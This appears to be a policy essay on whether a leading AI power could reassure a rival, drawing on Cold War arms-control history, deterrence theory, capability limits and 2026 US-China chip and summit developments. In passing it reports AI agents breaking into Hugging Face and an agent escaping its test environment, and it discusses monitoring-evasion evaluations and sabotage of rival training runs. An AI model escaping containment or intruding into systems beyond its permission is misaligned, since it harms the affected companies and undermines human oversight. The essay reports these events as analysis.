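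Reagan tried again the next morning. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said the United States would share the results out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would not threaten anyone. He also reminded Gorbachev that the Americans had offered nineteen times after the war to eliminate nuclear weapons, when only the United States had them. To Reagan those offers proved American good faith, but Molotov had condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The Soviets had never believed that offer, so citing it forty years later did nothing to make the new one more credible.

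The two leaders still came very close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years, but they couldn't agree on where the United States could test SDI. According to the U.S. State Department's *Cold War* (1986), Gorbachev insisted that the work stay in laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused because he had promised Americans that he wouldn't give up SDI and his conservative critics were already attacking him.

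Gorbachev asked for a limit on American weapons testing in space, while Reagan promised to share the finished shield later. The limit is worth more to the state that is behind. The Soviet Union could hope to see whether the United States was testing weapons in space, but it couldn't know in 1986 whether an American government would hand over the shield in 1996.

### Was Gorbachev right not to believe it?

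Reagan probably meant his offer to share missile defences with the Soviet Union, which *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) calls apparently sincere. But he expected that nobody could deploy the defences for about ten years, and he had to leave office in January 1989, so later presidents would have governed for more than three quarters of that time.

Savranskaya and Blanton expect that the American military and foreign policy establishment would have fiercely opposed the deal. Even a directive Reagan signed three weeks after the summit left out his statements about abolishing all nuclear weapons.

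Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer to share missile defense technology. The United States would then have been under pressure to deliver, and the public would have supported it. The question is fair, since the side that is behind can sometimes learn more by accepting an offer than by arguing about it. But Gorbachev would have had to drop his demand for a limit on testing while eliminating his own missiles. During the overnight negotiations at Reykjavik, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told Nitze, who had led the work on NSC-68, that the American position required "an exceptional level of trust".

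It is hard to say how much Gorbachev feared SDI. He said on the first day that it did not concern him militarily, and on the second that a space-based system would let the United States destroy the Soviet nuclear force. His scientists had told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a shield cheaply. If he believed them, he had less need for a share in SDI.

By 30 October the Soviet leadership was ready to allow tests on the ground and in the air, though not in space. This came too late, because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of his aides. The summit still helped produce the 1987 treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). The United States never built the shield, so no president had to decide whether to share it.

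### How far can these cases bear on AI?

These cases are better evidence about whether a rival will believe an offer than about whether sharing prevents war. Both American offers would have given the Soviet Union the main benefit only after it had taken risks of its own, and Moscow believed neither. The spies provided information immediately, and Moscow could check it. This suggests that a leader offering AI would do better to hand over something useful early than to promise a great deal later. Gorbachev doubted that a country unwilling to share milk factories would share missile defenses, and the same doubt applies to a government that offers its best models while refusing to sell chips.

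Timing may be harder with AI. The UN commission first voted more than six months after Baruch's speech, and the talks continued until 1949. A frontier AI model would be out of date by the end of such a negotiation, so the two sides couldn't usefully bargain over any particular model.

The Soviets also needed mines, reactors and several years to turn stolen knowledge into a bomb, but a thief with enough chips could run a stolen AI model immediately. The slow American response to atomic espionage is therefore a poor guide to how a leader would react to the theft of a powerful model.

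These cases provide little evidence about the danger that sharing AI is supposed to remove, which is that a state falling behind will attack before its rival gains a decisive advantage. In the 1940s the state that debated a preventive attack was the leader, and the Soviet Union had no good way to strike American territory. In 1986 the Soviet Union could have destroyed the United States, but Gorbachev talked about countermeasures, not about attacking before SDI was ready. Historians also have no deliberate transfer of decisive military technology to study. Atoms for Peace, a later American programme, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty spread civilian nuclear technology, which is much safer to give away.

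The superpowers never fought a nuclear war after the Soviets got the bomb, but that is only weak evidence that parity kept the peace, because forty years is too short a time to measure a small yearly risk well. If the risk under parity was 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1949 to 1989 was 82 per cent. If the risk was four times as high, at 2 per cent a year, the chance was still 45 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should end up only about 65 per cent confident in the lower one.

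Even that does not show whether a longer American nuclear monopoly would have been more dangerous. The monopoly lasted only four years, and the superpowers did not fight each other in those years either.

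## Could the leader reassure its rival without giving up its lead?

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev cared more about limits on American testing than about a share in the finished missile shield. A state that is behind in AI might also prefer limits or guarantees to a share of the leader's technology. These might suit the leader too, since it would keep more of its advantage. Whether they would work better than sharing depends on how far they would reassure the rival, whether the rival could verify them, and how much they would harm the leader if the rival proved hostile.

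| Measure | Would it remove the rival's fear? | Could the rival check it? | Cost to the leader if the rival is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing a current model | For some months, until the model is out of date | It could test the model, but not rule out a better one | Modest for one model, lasting for methods and chips |
| Promising restraint | Partly, if the rival doubts that dominance is coming | It could read the laws, but not future intentions | Low |
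| Building refusals into AI | Yes, if they held | Barely, with present methods | The leader loses some military uses of its AI |
| Leaving chips abroad as a forfeit | Only if losing them would hurt enough | Yes | The leader may lose the chips |
| Accepting a threat of sabotage | Only if sabotage would work | It would have to watch the leader's progress closely | The leader's data centres stay exposed |
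| No-strike pledges and resilience | Not if the lead grows quickly | Mostly not | Low |
| Agreeing limits on capability | Yes, while the limits hold | Only with auditors inside companies | Lost time |

### Promising not to use the power

Restraint is a leader's credible commitment not to threaten its rivals' survival even if it gains the power to do so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine how the United States could make such a commitment and find two obstacles. Penalties for breaking it that matter to a government today may no longer matter once AI has made that government far richer and stronger. The government may also change, through an election or because officials become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

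A costly signal is an action whose cost helps to make a promise believable. Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Would it hold back an aggressive leader? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters would punish it for breaking | Only if the punishment outweighs the gains from dominance |
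| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | Assets left with a third party | Only if losing them outweighs the gains from dominance |

Mobilizing troops can signal resolve in an ordinary crisis because a determined state has more to gain from it than a bluffing one. But when a leader tries to reassure a rival it could later dominate, an aggressive leader has more to gain than a restrained one. Suppose either leader would lose 10 in a war, and an aggressive leader would gain 50 by using its dominance while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid war, while the aggressive leader would accept up to 60 because peace also preserves its chance to dominate. Any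 sacrifice too large for the aggressive leader would also be too large for the restrained one, so making a sacrifice can't show the rival that the leader is restrained.

A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise can reassure the laggard. In this example, a penalty of at least 50 makes even an aggressive leader better off keeping its word, so the laggard doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces.

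A penalty that large is hard to create. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Punishment by other governments would matter little to a dominant state. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they think it would probably be too small.

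They also calculate how much doubt about future American governments the laggard could tolerate. Suppose the laggard would lose c from war and V from domination, and there is a probability p that a later American government would exploit its dominance despite the penalty. The laggard has a reason to attack if p is above c/V. If it would lose 10 from a limited strike and 100 from domination, a probability above 10 per cent is enough. If its only effective attack would start a nuclear war in which it would lose 80, it would tolerate a probability of up to 80 per cent. The leader therefore has to offer the most reassurance where the laggard can attack with little loss to itself.

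### Laws, officials and model rules

Some measures need no new technology. The United States could require developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Patell and Guest also suggest more oversight of Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive weapons projects, and a stronger role for Congress before a first strike.

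An AI-enabled attack might fall outside laws that Congress wrote with older wars in mind. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. If the attack were covert, the president could, in extraordinary circumstances, tell only eight senior members of Congress beforehand.

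The United States could try to reassure Beijing by passing a new law, which Beijing could read and which would give away no AI. But a government with overwhelming power could repeal or ignore the law. New rules for secret AI weapons could even alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were close.

### Could the leader make domination impossible?

A stronger approach is for the leader to remove its own option of dominating its rival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The leader might build AI that can't design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or AI that could do these things but always refuses.

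If a rival were sure that such a guarantee would hold, it would have nothing left to fear from the leader's AI. At present it couldn't be sure:

- Developers can't reliably make models refuse, and someone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that produced the refusals.
- The rival would have to check every model it knew about and rule out secret ones.
- AI that refused to work on weapons could still make scientific discoveries that the leader's armed forces used.
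- The model might help to build a successor that had no such limits.

A model that refuses to help build any successor without the same guarantee might solve the last problem. Such refusals would also make it harder for developers to correct mistakes in a model's goals, and someone could use the same technique to lock in bad principles. A government that took this approach would accept a greater risk of an AI accident to lower the risk of war.

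Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an attack, which they call active shields. The shield would have to recognise an attack even when one side was trying to fool it. A location limit is simpler. Engineers could program a missile to disable itself if it entered the rival's airspace. Either way, the rival would need to know that the leader wasn't building unrestricted weapons elsewhere.

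### Chips as a forfeit

The leader could also deposit something valuable with a third party, to be forfeited if the leader breaks its promise. Most deposits end at some point, so an aggressive leader could wait to get its money back and then attack. A deposit of AI chips avoids this problem because it needs no end date. The United States could keep a large number of chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it likes. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

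Patell and Guest doubt that a politically acceptable deposit would be large enough. The formula Cotra used for research progress supports their doubt. If the leader lost half its experimental compute, its algorithms would improve about 29 per cent more slowly, or 50 per cent if AI did nearly all the research. The loss would be serious, but the leader would still have the weapons and models that made it dominant.

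A dominant leader might also take the chips back by force. It would have to strike the host and the rival at about the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. The deposited chips are also a new target, as Iran's attacks on American-owned data centres in the Gulf showed. In Patell and Guest's model, the leader loses its deposit if the laggard attacks anyway.

### How sure is the rival that dominance is coming?

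Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if the rival is certain that the leader will gain dominance and wants to use it. Making it credible might then require both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. Restraint is more workable if the rival is unsure.

Suppose the laggard sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then threaten the laggard's survival. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent, enough to justify the limited strike in the earlier example. If restraint measures cut the third figure to 35 per cent, the combined chance falls below 9 per cent and the strike no longer makes sense. If the laggard is already certain that the United States would gain dominance, the measures would have to cut the third figure below 10 per cent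 to have the same effect.

The promise may not have to last forever, either. A laggard that expects to catch up eventually only needs reassurance until then.

However, this kind of restraint protects only a rival's survival. A leader could keep its promise and still drive a hard bargain over trade or territory, though a nuclear-armed rival probably wouldn't go to war over that. Sharing AI would address more of the rival's fears, because a stronger rival can also defend its lesser interests.

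### Letting the rival keep a way to stop you

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that doesn't rely on the leader's promises. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first perhaps by covertly degrading a training run and ultimately by physically damaging data centres. They think this threat would deter states from trying, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. Mazarr quotes their forecast that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

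They make two claims, that states will behave this way and that the resulting balance is the safest available path. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the first claim into three steps. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States built superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay the American effort by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent.

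The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to become a major war. The attacks Delaney considers range from hacking to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, so most of these confrontations needn't begin with missiles, but the risk is still high for a system meant to keep the peace.

Besides the difficulty of hitting so many targets, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues objected that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and that no obvious threshold marks the moment to act. They also argued that a state might reach superintelligence before its rival struck, and then use it to block the attack. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion and might act on a mistaken belief.

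Mazarr's strongest objection is that mutual assured AI malfunction works only if a strike on the other side's AI can succeed, whereas nuclear deterrence held in the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other by striking first.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest quote this and object that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider whether a state could deliberately build such trust.

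Delaney also collects better answers on thresholds from the debate, without endorsing them all. One is that an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility makes it more careful. Another is that a state could begin with minor sabotage, which would show how worried it was and leave time to negotiate. Neither does much to stop states from misreading each other, because AI progress is hard to see from outside.

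People who want this balance to work would have reason to tolerate leaks. Delaney notes that they might want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and might accept less than the highest level of computer security so that rivals could see what was happening. But a rival that can see into a company's systems, or disable them, may also be able to copy its models, and then all the drawbacks of tolerating theft would apply.

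### Staying calm and hard to hurt

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite, a programme he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind, and make its data centres and the rest of society much harder to damage. This last measure matters most to Mazarr because he wants any attacker to expect the United States to survive and retaliate.

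His case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. An AI that made great progress in one field might make little in another, and factories would still need years to turn discoveries into products. If so, no single moment would give one country control over the other. The nearer danger would be separate incidents, some caused by criminals and some by AI systems that people had failed to control. In February he expected the first within months, and in July OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face.

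METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. That makes it harder to assume change will be gradual, though even a much faster pace could leave governments time to react. If the American lead grew quickly, Mazarr's programme would give China little new reason to feel safe. A promise not to attack China's data centres wouldn't stop it from falling behind, and stronger American defences would take away one of its few ways to respond.

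Two parts of the programme also conflict over verification. Mazarr wants each side to know more about the other's AI, but his protective measures include hiding and dispersing data centres. If both countries did that, each would find it harder to rule out a secret project by the other.

### Building the limit into the chips

Aarne and Petrie's proposed security chips could let a laggard run a shared model safely. Both countries could also use them to keep a rough balance in dangerous capabilities, even if one would otherwise pull far ahead. For instance, the chips might block models with certain military abilities while still letting the leader use better AI in medicine or business.

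This would reassure the laggard more than a promise would, because the laggard could test the chips. A hostile laggard would also gain less from this than from receiving model weights. But Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop, so it couldn't settle a crisis next year. As with built-in refusals, general research could still lead to weapons. Older chips would also lack the controls, so governments would have to count or retire them.

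### Agreeing how capable AI may become

The newest proposals would slow the most capable systems themselves. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

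They want to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He published OpenAI's own scores, even though they would show competitors where the company stood, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

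Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for loss, another way to express perplexity:

| OpenAI model | Loss after the first stage | Anthropic's capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Such a limit could also push companies to use more reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan thinks this would make AI more likely to depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

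Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives that letter zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Scores can also mislead when nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more pieces than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per piece.

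Kaplan therefore wants companies to track not only loss but also how capable the finished model is, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors would work inside the companies and check models that outsiders can't use. Checking these unreleased models matters most for China, because it has the most reason to fear them.

In the same exchange, Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated, which makes secret projects more worrying. About 29,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed could do that much computing in 100 days, using roughly 38 megawatts. Inspectors looking only for 100,000-chip sites could miss a cluster that size, though Anthropic also needed a great deal of other compute for research.

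### Would a limit preserve the lead?

These are proposals for companies rather than a treaty, but a shared limit would have much the same effect on rivals as sharing. The leader reaches the limit first and waits. If its rival is seven months behind and keeps its pace, it reaches the limit seven months later, and the two countries have roughly equal models without any transfer. The leader has lost its seven-month lead but kept its methods secret.

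Those methods would continue to improve. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would build up discoveries they weren't yet using, and could make very rapid progress if the limit ended. A laggard whose models had caught up might therefore still fear a sudden American jump. Spies could also steal the discoveries while the limit was in place. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, but would like it much better if it also restrained this hidden progress.

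If China refused to join, or joined and cheated, the United States could lift the limit. It would have lost time, but the concession would be mostly reversible, unlike a gift of training methods. Two companies have already delayed training for short periods. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and Constantin quotes it as saying the pause came at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks in November. Six weeks is only about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and neither company was trying to reassure China.

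### What could go together with partial sharing?

Capability limits fit best with sharing because they address its greatest weakness, which is that a shared model normally falls behind within months. If the leader agreed not to build anything much better, the shared model would stay close to the frontier for as long as the limit lasted. The leader could share one finished model at the limit and keep its training methods, which are the hardest thing to take back once shared. China would still need enough chips to run the model and a way to check that the United States wasn't secretly building the next one.

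Restraint measures require so little of the leader that it could add them to almost any deal. China would also find a pledge to respect its sovereignty easier to believe from a government that had just given it something useful. The leader could back up the deal by keeping chips abroad that it would lose if it broke its promise. The host country might let the laggard use the forfeited chips instead of destroying them, so breaking the promise would strengthen the leader's rival.

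The threat of sabotage is harder to combine with the rest. It could discourage the leader from abandoning a sharing deal only if American data centres stayed vulnerable, and Mazarr's plan would protect them. Protection seems the better choice, because China would be tempted to attack vulnerable data centres in a crisis over Taiwan. The United States could protect its sites with stronger buildings, backup systems and better computer security while leaving them visible to satellites and inspectors. If it hid them, China would have no good way to tell whether the limit was holding.

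## What are the United States and China conceding to each other now?

China can buy some advanced American AI chips under licence, and anyone in the United States can download China's best open models. The two countries' presidents have met three times in 2026 and agreed to discuss the dangers of AI. But neither government has offered the other its AI to prevent a war. American chip sales come closest, but their defenders mostly cite revenue and keeping China dependent on American technology.

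### Selling chips to a reluctant buyer

In August 2025 the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips in China, in return for Commerce Department licences to sell them. The chips included Nvidia's H20, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2025). Matt Pottinger, who helped design the first Trump administration's China policy, and others had just warned in an open letter that H20 sales endangered America's military and economic edge. The levy did not address that danger. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) describes the scheme as a muddle of security, economic and trade aims.

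Beijing didn't welcome Nvidia's chips. By late September its internet regulator had told Chinese companies not to buy them, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes.

Trump and Xi then agreed to a trade truce in South Korea. China promised to effectively remove its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). About six weeks later, Trump decided to let China buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The Carnegie Endowment points out that he had already won the truce without offering any chips and doesn't seem to have received anything for the H200.

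The Commerce Department put the H200 policy into a rule in January 2026. In May it approved sales to Chinese technology companies, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. But licensed chips still weren't shipping in September, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" from China and that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

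Bessent's explanation was that China wants to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. Carnegie similarly says that Beijing makes customers keep using Huawei's products and lets foreign chips fill the gaps. China's push for a domestic supply of chips began long before the American controls.

There is also a good strategic reason for this, since a country that builds its AI industry on licensed chips gives the seller a way to hurt it later. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others defend the sales partly on this ground. They argue that sales would keep China dependent on American compute, while tighter controls would push it towards self-reliance. Sharing meant to prevent war should make the laggard feel safer, but these sales are supposed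 to give the United States a hold over China.

### How far do the sales close the gap?

China uses much more computing power than it makes. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, wrote shortly before the May summit that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms (McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). Rhodium, which counts all the computing power available to Chinese firms, puts the American advantage at only about sixfold. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because McGuire's covers a year's production and Rhodium's covers the total in use. But the difference is large enough to suggest that China depends heavily on chips it buys, rents or smuggles.

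Rhodium projects the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 under two American policies. In the first, the United States lets Chinese companies rent compute, but only through large American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdraws the H200 licences. American compute would be about seven times Chinese compute under the first policy and 12 times under the second. If American compute were the same in both cases, China would have about 40 per cent less compute under the second policy than under the first.

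By 2030 the result would also depend on how fast China learns to make chips. The last two columns of this table use the formula Cotra used for research progress, assuming the two countries' researchers are equally productive.

| American policy | China's chip production | American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute, 2030 | Pace of China's algorithmic progress relative to America's | The same, if AI does nearly all the research |
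| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renting through American companies | Grows slowly | 5 | 45% | 20% |
| Renting through American companies | Grows quickly | 3 | 58% | 33% |
| Strict controls | Grows slowly | 17 | 24% | 6% |
| Strict controls | Grows quickly | 5 | 45% | 20% |

Even the most generous combination of concessions leaves China well short of parity. It would slow the growth of the gap, which might keep China from despairing of its position, but only if Beijing trusted the supply. If China succeeds in making its own chips under strict controls, it does as well as it would by making few and renting chips from America, so Beijing has another reason to put its own factories first.

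Rhodium doesn't expect the United States to follow either policy consistently. It thinks shifting influence in the White House and fear of Chinese retaliation will probably produce a policy between the two.

### Loopholes that officials left open

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could rent advanced American chips in foreign data centres, and some officials appear to have known about suspicious cases without acting. Rhodium recounts reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department reportedly paused that investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it. It also waited months to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, although Bessent and others were pressing it to act. It blacklisted Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations on 23 November, after the story became a scandal.

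Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. If they are right, the United States was tolerating leakage, but reportedly because of pressure from a company that profits from chip sales. The leakage gave China some compute but no evidence about American intentions.

The November rule closed much of this gap. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It covers data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of processing power. That limit, given in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, less than 3 per cent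 of the cluster that could train one of Anthropic's 2026 models in 100 days. The rule should therefore cover any serious attempt to train a frontier model. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

The same rule loosened one control by removing an export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The Trump administration had already said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the regulation containing the classification. Weights are what a sharing deal would most likely transfer, but Morrison Foerster presents the removal as part of a general repeal of an abandoned policy, so it may not be meant as an opening to China. American companies also have their own reasons to keep their best weights secret.

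### What did the leaders agree?

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan notes that they signed nothing on the subject. CSIS judges in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing mainly wanted to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls.

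Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI) in which the two countries would exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications, but says the summit had no major breakthroughs.

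The incident channel could prevent a war more directly than the chip sales do. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the American government. A quick, believable explanation would then matter a great deal, and neither country would have to give up any technology to provide one.

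Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Trump told reporters that the two would work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). Bessent gave the most specific description the next day, telling CNBC first that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and then that no *major* military operation should begin without a human. The second version covers only the start of major operations, but an officer who spends ten seconds approving an AI's list of targets might satisfy either one.

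China's official account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026) says Xi urged both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, but doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. A week later, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

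McGuire had predicted before the May summit that nuclear weapons would probably remain the only military area where both countries would give up the advantages of AI. The United States and China had agreed in 2024 that a human would always decide whether to use those weapons. The new promise, as Bessent describes it, goes much further. McGuire may have been too pessimistic, but it seems more likely that the promise requires them to give up little, because nobody has yet defined human involvement or proposed a way to check it.

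Even a strict promise to keep humans in charge of every operation wouldn't remove the motive for preventive war, because a government could keep that promise and still use better AI to design its weapons, plan its campaigns and dominate its rival. The promise might, however, make an accidental war less likely.

One political reassurance may affect the risk of attack more directly. According to Xiong, Trump told Xi that the United States doesn't support independence for Taiwan. Anything that makes a crisis over Taiwan less likely could reduce the danger even if the AI gap stays the same. But the reassurance is only a statement, and Trump or his successor could change it.

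The technology dispute continued through the summit. The rule on rented compute took effect on the day the leaders met. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

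### What does China give away?

American developers can freely study and use the models that Chinese companies publish. That is generous in a sense, but it does little to reassure the United States, which already has better models. The releases are probably aimed at other countries. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI while it talks to Washington.

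China is also preparing export controls, and in October 2026 it published a draft covering 23 AI technologies. Both governments therefore want to decide which parts of their AI industries foreigners can use. A licensing system could help with a sharing deal, because a government can't offer technology in return for a promise if its companies are free to sell it anyway. It could equally give China a new way to retaliate.

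Chinese officials say they want to cooperate on AI safety, but many people in China suspect that American safety proposals are a way to hold the country back. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other AI executives called for a slowdown in September, the state-run Global Times quoted experts, rather than officials, who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China (Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American who met Communist Party advisers and others in Beijing recalls mentioning Cold War nuclear coordination as a model, to which a Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

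The suspicion has some basis. Rhodium explains that Anthropic and others who want limits on frontier AI think the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, so they favour very strict export controls. To Beijing, a plan that forces China to slow down while the United States does so voluntarily would look much like containment, whatever its supporters intend.

Chinese researchers seem to take the risks seriously. A column reprinted by Jewish World Review reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. It argues that it is harder to persuade officials that safety isn't a pretext for holding China back.

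### Should Washington threaten to slow China down?

Goldstein and Salib, the philosopher and the lawyer who proposed a joint laboratory in 2025, argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must also be ready to threaten throttling to win a slowdown that binds both countries.

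Goldstein and Salib's view of China's motives has hardly changed. In 2025 they warned that coming second could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance. A country that believes this won't agree to give away its chance to catch up. But their remedy has changed considerably. The joint laboratory offered China equal access to the best AI, while the new proposal uses the prospect of harm to bring China to an agreement on the pace of AI development.

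Compute is the most obvious thing for the United States to restrict. Rhodium projects that in 2030, moving from the lenient policy to strict controls would cut China's available compute by about 70 per cent if its chip production grows slowly and by 40 per cent if it grows quickly, again assuming that American compute is the same under either policy. Carrying out the threat would therefore still hurt China in 2030, but less if its chip production had grown quickly.

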